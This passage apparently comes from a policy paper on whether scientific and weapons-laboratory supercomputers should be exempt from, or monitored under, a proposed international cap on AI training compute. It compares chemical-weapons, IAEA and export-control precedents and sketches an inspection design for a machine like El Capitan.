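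A test based on declared purpose could exempt an oil company while leaving a university monitored, which few governments would want. HPC7 may have the best claim of the five to be a pure simulation machine. Oil companies use such computers to turn seismic echoes into images of underground rock and to model how oil and gas flow through it. Alps, however, has openly trained a large language model. An exemption for scientific research might also leave out El Capitan, whose main use is military. Its owners would then need a separate exemption for weapons work, which the states that objected to nuclear simulation in 1996 would be likely to resist.

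Eagle is a cloud system with no fixed purpose, so one customer may run a weather simulation on it and the next may train a language model. Drafters could apply the test to each job instead of each machine, but inspectors would then have to classify jobs, which would produce false alarms.

An exemption could be based on capacity, which is the easiest property to check but has little to do with whether a machine is used for science. Microsoft's cloud system, Eagle, lies between HPC7 and JUPITER in capacity, so a limit high enough to exempt JUPITER would also exempt Eagle. El Capitan, whose work is the most secret, is the largest of the five and would be the last to qualify.

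A size exemption makes more sense for small research clusters. A cluster of 64 H100s running at a third of its FP16 peak would need about eighteen months to reach 10^24 FLOP. A university with such a cluster could therefore register it and accept occasional checks instead of moving it into a monitored facility.

### How a state could use an exemption

If El Capitan were exempt, the US government could use it to train a model with 70 billion weights, and someone watching the site from outside would have little to notice. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 19 hours, and the machine would probably draw about as much power as it does during a demanding simulation. At six operations per weight per token, that is enough for about 2.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 terabytes of text, which fits on one large hard drive. The finished model would take up 140 GB at two bytes per weight and would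 fit on a memory stick.

The government could also train on the laboratory's machine more than once. Training for a whole year would stop the laboratory's weapons calculations, so the government is unlikely to do that in normal times, but occasional runs of a few days would disrupt the laboratory's work very little.

Other members might still learn of the project from a defector or an intelligence service, but they would need a way to act on that information. In the MIRI draft, members that suspect a violation can request a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council must approve. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, and its proactive decisions require consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote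 against it (Article IX, paragraph 17). A similar rule would make an exemption much less dangerous, although no state has yet requested a challenge inspection under the Convention.

The other route is to build a new AI cluster and call it scientific. A government might not even have to lie. Solstice, the AI cluster planned for Argonne, will belong to a national laboratory and serve researchers. With about 250,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of peak, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in under four hours and 5 × 10^26 in about 70 days. If machines like it were exempt, every government would have a reason to put its new AI capacity into laboratories, and AI companies would have a reason to offer those laboratories partnerships. New computing power would then go to exempt machines instead of monitored ones.

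### Exclusions in existing treaties and laws

#### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest model for a ban that must hold everywhere. Article II(9) lists the "purposes not prohibited": research, medicine, industry and other peaceful uses; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on poisoning people; and law enforcement. Under Article II(1), a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for one of these purposes and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose.

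The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes from its ban but not from monitoring. Part VI of its Verification Annex limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for these purposes, and inspectors visit the places that make them. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare it. A cluster rule modeled on this would allow simulation, require states to declare the machines used for it, cap the total capacity of those machines in each state, and exempt the smallest research clusters from declaration.

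The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving a permitted purpose undefined. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the convention permits. Members did not decide until December 2021 that using such aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. An exemption for "scientific research" would rely on a term that is no clearer, and it would apply to AI models, which change much faster than nerve agents.

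#### Nuclear material in submarines

The closest parallel to an exemption for weapons laboratories is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model inspection agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. Paragraph 14 lets such a state withdraw nuclear material from inspections, known as safeguards, for a military use other than explosives. Its drafters had submarine reactors in mind.

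Article 14 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Australia and the Agency* (1974) follows the model. To take nuclear material out of safeguards for military use, Australia must inform the IAEA, confirm that the material will not go into weapons during that time, and agree on the period or circumstances with the agency. It must also keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The arrangement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", which would suit a weapons laboratory very well.

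Nobody knows how well the clause works, because no state had used it by 2021, nearly fifty years after the IAEA published it. That year Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States. Rauf (2023), a former IAEA official, writes that the IAEA's governing board had a "fractious" discussion of the issue in November 2021, and that no navy using highly enriched fuel wants inspectors within ten kilometres of its fleet. In a paper published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/1213*, China objects that AUKUS would involve four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 nuclear devices. The partners reply in the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported that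 talks with the IAEA on the arrangement were continuing.

However, the partners are no longer asking for a simple exemption. They promise in the UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) that the IAEA will be able to verify that nobody has diverted material at any stage of the submarines' lives. Carlson (2021), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, takes a similar view in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use*. He argues that paragraph 14 sets aside the usual safeguards but does not stop a state and the IAEA from agreeing on others. He also thinks the board should reject an arrangement based on a narrow reading of the clause if the IAEA can show that the arrangement is inadequate.

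Paragraph 14 would work less well for chips than for uranium. A state that diverts fuel to a bomb has less fuel afterwards, so an inspector who later regains access can compare what remains with the earlier record. Training a forbidden model does not use up chips, so an inspector who returned to an exempt supercomputer could count every processor without learning what the machine had computed.

#### The US national security exclusion

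In December 1967, during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States offered to open its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. These offers helped win over industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which did not want to accept inspections that their competitors escaped. The same exclusion is now in Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2009 and gives the IAEA wider access. The United States decides for itself what the exclusion covers.

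Other states can accept this exclusion because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspections there are mostly meant to show fairness, so it matters little if inspectors miss something. A ban on training above a limit would bind the United States and China as much as any other state, and the excluded laboratories would be among the easiest places for them to break it. Article 1.b is therefore a poor model for the MIRI draft, although it shows that states will accept intrusive rules more readily if the great powers submit to at least part of them.

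#### AI laws

The EU AI Act is one of two recent AI texts with broad exclusions for military work and research. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, describes it as a law for the EU market that excludes military and exclusively scientific uses. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and development before a product reaches the market.

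The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, has similar exclusions in Article 3. Paragraph 2 lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. Paragraph 3 exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Paragraph 4 exempts national defence altogether.

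These exclusions suit laws that protect people from AI systems in use. If a university trains a model on JUPITER and later sells it, the EU's rules apply once the model reaches the market, which is early enough to protect customers. But a ban on training has to take effect before the model exists. Copying the research exclusion into such a ban would exempt nearly all AI development, because every company trains its models before it releases them.

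#### The small-order exception

A size-based exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, Section 740.29, would have let chipmakers export up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips, the capacity of 1,700 H100s, to any one owner each calendar year without a licence. In a fact sheet, the White House said that most chip orders were below this level, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations "for clearly innocuous purposes".

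The rule let companies use the exception on the same terms as universities, unless they were based in, or had their headquarters in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security required each buyer to certify that the order would not take it over the annual limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the bureau within 30 days. Exporters also had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, and could not sell through distributors under the exception.

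The limit applied per owner and per year, so a buyer could have accumulated 5,100 H100s in three years, and ten separately owned universities could have bought 17,000 in one. This was tolerable because the rule concerned only the most advanced models, restricting exports of weights for those trained with 10^26 operations or more. Running at a third of their peak, 1,700 H100s would need more than five years to perform that many operations, but only three weeks to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24.

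The exception was never tested in practice. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

### Conditions that would narrow an exemption

If negotiators decided that an agreement needed some exemption, they could make it much narrower than "scientific supercomputers". A closed list of named machines would be safer than a category, because a government could not add a new AI cluster to it without the consent of the others. The list could give each machine's site and number of chips, as paragraph 14 requires for the quantity of nuclear material. Each exemption could also expire when the laboratory replaces the machine, typically within five to seven years, so that it would not apply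 to a successor many times as fast.

A national cap, modelled on the one-tonne limit for chemicals, would stop the exempt sector from growing. A cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would allow El Capitan but not Solstice. If El Capitan and Mission, the next weapons machine at Los Alamos, together exceeded the cap, the United States would have to choose between them.

Governments could also forbid large training runs on exempt machines and require laboratories to do them on monitored clusters. Open centres could accept this, since they publish most of their AI work anyway. Weapons laboratories would object, because they want to train models on classified data and could not easily move that data to a cluster with foreign inspectors. Unless other members could observe the exempt machines, they would also have to trust the laboratories to comply.

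Whether these conditions are enough depends on the training limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a state that used its whole 50,000-chip allowance would need about 70 days to reach it, and the resulting model would be well behind the leading ones. Other governments might accept that risk in return for an agreement. With the MIRI limit of 10^24, the same machines would reach the limit in 17 hours, regardless of any list, cap or expiry date. The other members would then need regular evidence from the machine itself, and a laboratory that supplied it would be covered on special terms instead of exempt.

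## Covering them on adapted terms

Covering a weapons supercomputer means letting other states check it without seeing weapons data. The MIRI draft allows for this but leaves the choice of methods to the technical body.

### What the MIRI draft requires of a supercomputer

Article V, on the register, would burden Livermore the least, because the laboratory has already published most of what El Capitan's entry would contain. The difficulty is that Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that both can make their own checks. Anything Livermore or Shenzhen told the technical body would therefore reach both governments.

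The continuous checks on chip use under Article VII could include a remote switch that lets the Executive Council disable the chips, and no government would fit one to a computer that its nuclear warheads depend on. Paragraph 5 could avoid this problem by having the technical body match its methods to how sensitive a cluster is and how likely it is to do AI work. A sensitive site might then get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

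Scher and colleagues had in mind military and intelligence data centres that have nothing to do with AI. El Capitan is used for military work, but its owners also train AI models on it. Its sensitivity is a reason for lighter checks and its AI work is a reason for heavier ones, and the draft does not specify which should take priority. Paragraph 5 also does not lower the standard of proof, so the laboratory would still have to switch the machine off if the lighter methods gave too little assurance.

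Scher and colleagues also worry that different treatment could weaken the agreement if members saw it as unfair. The worry is reasonable because the states with the most sensitive machines are the nuclear powers, including the two that would run the Executive Council. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having inspectors answer the same question about every machine, such as whether it has trained a model above the limit, and varying only how they obtain the answer.

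Article IV, on training, would be the hardest for a weapons laboratory to accept. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and the laboratory would have to hand over copies of the model on request. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of any model that existed before the agreement, such as the Llama 3 models that the weapons laboratories have used. El Capitan would reach that ceiling in under two hours at a third of its peak speed. The technical body could authorise an exception for stockpile work, but either the United States or China could veto it.

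### Other verification designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The checks are designed to catch thousands of chips working for months. Two thousand H100s at half of peak do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is five times the MIRI limit. The checks were therefore not meant to catch a run that El Capitan could finish in a day.

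For non-AI jobs on AI chips, Baker and colleagues list several options. The owner could move the job to ordinary processors, which would leave most of El Capitan idle. Inspectors could classify the job from its code or its data traffic, or use a checking method designed for that kind of program. If the work is not secret, they could examine it directly, which would suit JUPITER and Alps.

Their sensor layer depends on what they call compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much arithmetic the chips could have done and the owner has to match it with declared work. Simulations would leave a large gap between the two. A simulation that mostly waits for memory may reach only 5 per cent of peak, so if inspectors assumed 50 per cent, nine-tenths of the estimated capacity would look unexplained. Power readings would narrow the gap, because a waiting chip draws less power, but they probably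 would not close it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that treaties may have to cover them. In its main scheme, the owner's equipment produces a short code from the data in each computation. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any change to the data would change the code. The owner gives the codes to the other side and later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. An agreed program there confirms that the data match the codes, tests them against the rules and releases only the result.

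This could work well for a company's trade secrets, but a weapons laboratory would have to carry warhead data into a building that foreign engineers helped to design, which US secrecy law would probably forbid. Harack and colleagues themselves doubt that states would accept such detailed records for military hardware. They suggest building small military data centres in shipping containers, an idea they call speculative. Inspectors would examine and seal the containers before the owner moved them to a secret location. El Capitan is far too big for a container and its location is public, but inspecting a machine once and then sealing it could also work in a fixed hall.

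They also suggest allowing each state a limited number of exemptions at first and tightening the limit over time. They advise keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites, so that inspectors can visit it without seeing anything secret. Livermore, by contrast, uses one machine for both warhead work and AI.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the nuclear agency's inspection tools one by one to see what AI inspectors could learn from them.

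### Managed access to chemical and nuclear sites

Under managed access, the host of an inspection may shield secrets but must still give inspectors enough access to check compliance. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets out how this works in a challenge inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals or their traces, so that the results do not reveal what else the site makes. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation.

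Article 7 of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol has a similar rule for nuclear sites. A state may ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information, but the arrangements must not stop the agency from gaining credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material.

Such arrangements can protect a site's secrets but leave inspectors with doubts and the inspected country under suspicion. In 2015 Iran let the IAEA investigate Parchin, a military site, on condition that Iranian staff collected the dust samples while the agency watched through cameras. The agency found a few particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose.

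Managed access suits chemicals better than computing because inspectors can collect chemical evidence without seeing what the host wants to keep secret. They can test a wipe from a covered reactor vessel without learning how the vessel works. On a supercomputer, the running program is both the secret and the evidence, so a host that logged off its computers would remove everything the inspectors had come to check. Chemical traces also last for days, so the convention can give a host up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site, but a laboratory could delete a model in seconds.

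Nuclear arms control offers a closer parallel. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons inside a closed container. The instruments would show inspectors only a green or red light to indicate whether the plutonium met agreed criteria. The three never put the system into routine use, but the work shows that weapons laboratories will consider letting secret material be measured if inspectors see only the result.

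### Safeguard plans for exported supercomputers

Governments have also monitored supercomputer use before. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all supercomputers, and the two governments agreed on common export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* lists this agreement alongside CoCom, the Western committee that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc.

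A buyer in a country of concern could get a machine only with a safeguard plan, which typically set out who could use it, for what purposes, and how the site would control access and record jobs. US licensing officials also wanted to know about every remote user and whether each could run any program or only a specific application. That distinction would be useful for AI, because a user who can run only an approved weather code cannot train a language model.

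In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 for monsoon forecasting, after refusing to sell it a faster model, and attached conditions to prevent its use in weapons work. India founded its own supercomputing centre the next year and had built a parallel machine by 1991. Export controls on GPUs had a similar effect on the builders of LineShine.

The plans lost their importance as ordinary computers caught up. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Two years later officials were treating 3,000 to 5,000 as the middle of the range, and buyers could reach supercomputer speeds by linking cheaper processors. The government relaxed the controls again in January 1996, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office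 of the US Congress. GAO found that foreign competition was limited and that American makers reported no lost sales, so competition does not explain the change well.

The checks that remained were weak. GAO found that officials who visited exported machines confirmed where they were but not how their owners used them. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO had suggested physically modifying exported machines to prevent upgrades, but the responsible departments never examined the idea. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. If inspectors only counted chips, a register under Article V would also fail to show how the machines were used.

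### A design for a classified exascale machine

Inspectors could combine parts of these schemes on a machine like El Capitan, with its 11,250 or so nodes. The figures below are illustrative.

The best time to check the declared inventory is before the machine does secret work. The laboratory could let inspectors examine El Capitan's successor while it was still on an unclassified network. They would count the racks and open a random sample of nodes. If one node in a hundred differed from the declaration, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the machine was already in secret use, the laboratory would first have to stop it, cut the power to clear its memory, and cover screens and storage.

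Inspectors would then fit a power meter to each rack and connect the meters to a sealed computer in the hall with no link to the outside. One reading per second would be enough to follow a typical training run without revealing much about a weapons calculation. The sealed computer would also collect the chip counters that record which number formats each job uses. To make sure the equipment had no hidden transmitter, the laboratory could take apart units chosen at random, as Baker and colleagues suggest. They would also have inspectors read the logs only on site, with the owner watching.

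The laboratory would vet the inspectors and escort them. The MIRI draft already requires both sides to approve the team for a challenge inspection. Vetting would let inspectors enter the hall but not see weapons data, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid for most nationalities. A host could abuse its power to reject inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval from about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country. It would help to limit a host to rejecting, say, a quarter of the names on a list.

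The sealed computer would report green or red once a week, depending on whether the supercomputer appeared to have done more than 10^24 FLOP of training that week. One such answer a week would reveal almost nothing about warheads. But at the false-alarm rate of today's classifiers, a week of pure simulation on El Capitan would register as about 4 × 10^23 FLOP of training. A laboratory that knew this could train at 5 × 10^23 FLOP a week, stay green, and finish a forbidden run in two weeks. A running total would catch this, but the false readings would also add up and turn the result red within weeks, even if the laboratory did no training.

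A yearly cap on the laboratory's chip-hours for jobs that use short number formats (FP16 or FP8) would largely solve this problem. The cap would apply to the total across the whole machine, so that nobody could evade it by splitting a long job. Cautious inspectors would set it by assuming that the chips always run at their FP16 peak.

| Limit on a training run | Yearly allowance, assuming peak speed | Share of El Capitan's year | Share if inspectors assume a third of peak |
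|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 283,000 chip-hours | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million chip-hours | 7% | 22% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 142 million chip-hours | 36% | No cap needed |

Scher and colleagues count training in FP16-equivalents or raw operations, whichever total is higher. El Capitan's chips do twice as many operations in FP8 as in FP16, so an FP8 job would use up the allowance twice as fast as an FP16 job.

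Under the cap, almost all the remaining work would be in FP64, where El Capitan is about sixteen times slower. The false readings would shrink by the same factor, so a day of simulation would register as less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP of training. The sealed computer could then keep a running total over three months, and legitimate work would add up to about a third of 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory that trained in FP64 and stayed below the red line would need three to four and a half months to complete a forbidden run, instead of 19 hours. This assumes that the classifier recognises training as well in FP64 as in shorter formats, which researchers would have to test. Simulations in FP32 would also need their own limit.

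A red light or a credible tip would trigger a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and its territory can face at most 20 such inspections a year. A day is enough time to delete a model, so the sealed computer would have to keep its readings for a year or more. The laboratory would first explain the suspicious job in general terms. If that failed, it could run an open program of the same type on Tuolumne, El Capitan's unclassified counterpart, to show that such programs produce the same power trace. The last step would be to stop the machine while talks continued, which Baker and colleagues list as an emergency measure. The design would also need the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule for challenges, so that neither the United States nor China could block one alone.

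### Where the design could fail

The laboratory would control the building, and Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to hardware can defeat any controls built into it. The cap depends on counter readings, and Livermore's engineers might feed false ones to the sealed computer. Power meters are a partial check, since a chip training in FP16 is unlikely to draw power in the same pattern as one running a fluid simulation in FP64. Frequent visits and seals on the cables would make tampering riskier but would not rule it out.

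LineShine would be harder to check than El Capitan. China would have to supply LX2 processors and let inspectors train a classifier on them, which might reveal more about its chip industry than it wanted to disclose.

An honest laboratory could also get a red light it couldn't explain. The Tuolumne demonstration works only if an open program resembles the secret one. If none does, the laboratory must either reveal something about a weapons calculation or leave other governments to suspect the worst, as Iran did at Parchin.

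The design also cannot detect machines that a state has not declared. A government that wanted to cheat might prefer a hidden cluster to a laboratory full of sensors, and only intelligence services or defectors would be likely to find the cluster. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblower schemes would work in militaries or secret government projects, where the state can choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

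### What it would cost the laboratory

The contract for El Capitan was worth about $600 million. If the machine serves for six years, each idle day wastes about $270,000. Shutting it down one day a month for inspections would waste about $3.3 million a year, or 3 per cent of the machine's time. Inspecting repairs would add to this. If each node needed a new part once in five years, technicians would open about six nodes a day, and inspectors would have to witness the work or check it afterwards in batches.

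If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the cap would burden the laboratory far more than the visits. The laboratory could use short formats for only about six hours of full-machine time a year, which would end most AI work on El Capitan and slow any simulation that uses 16-bit arithmetic. The cap would affect Los Alamos more, because Mission's emulated FP64 will run on short-format units. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, El Capitan would have 26 days a year, enough for a good deal of AI research.

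Laboratories could recover some of the lost AI work by following the advice to separate it from sensitive equipment. Livermore might run its classified AI training on a cluster of 64 H100s. The cluster would still need monitoring, but it is slow enough that inspectors could check it every few months. The draft's limit of 10^23 operations for retraining an existing model would allow 55 days of computing on this cluster, enough to adapt a model to the laboratory's own documents.
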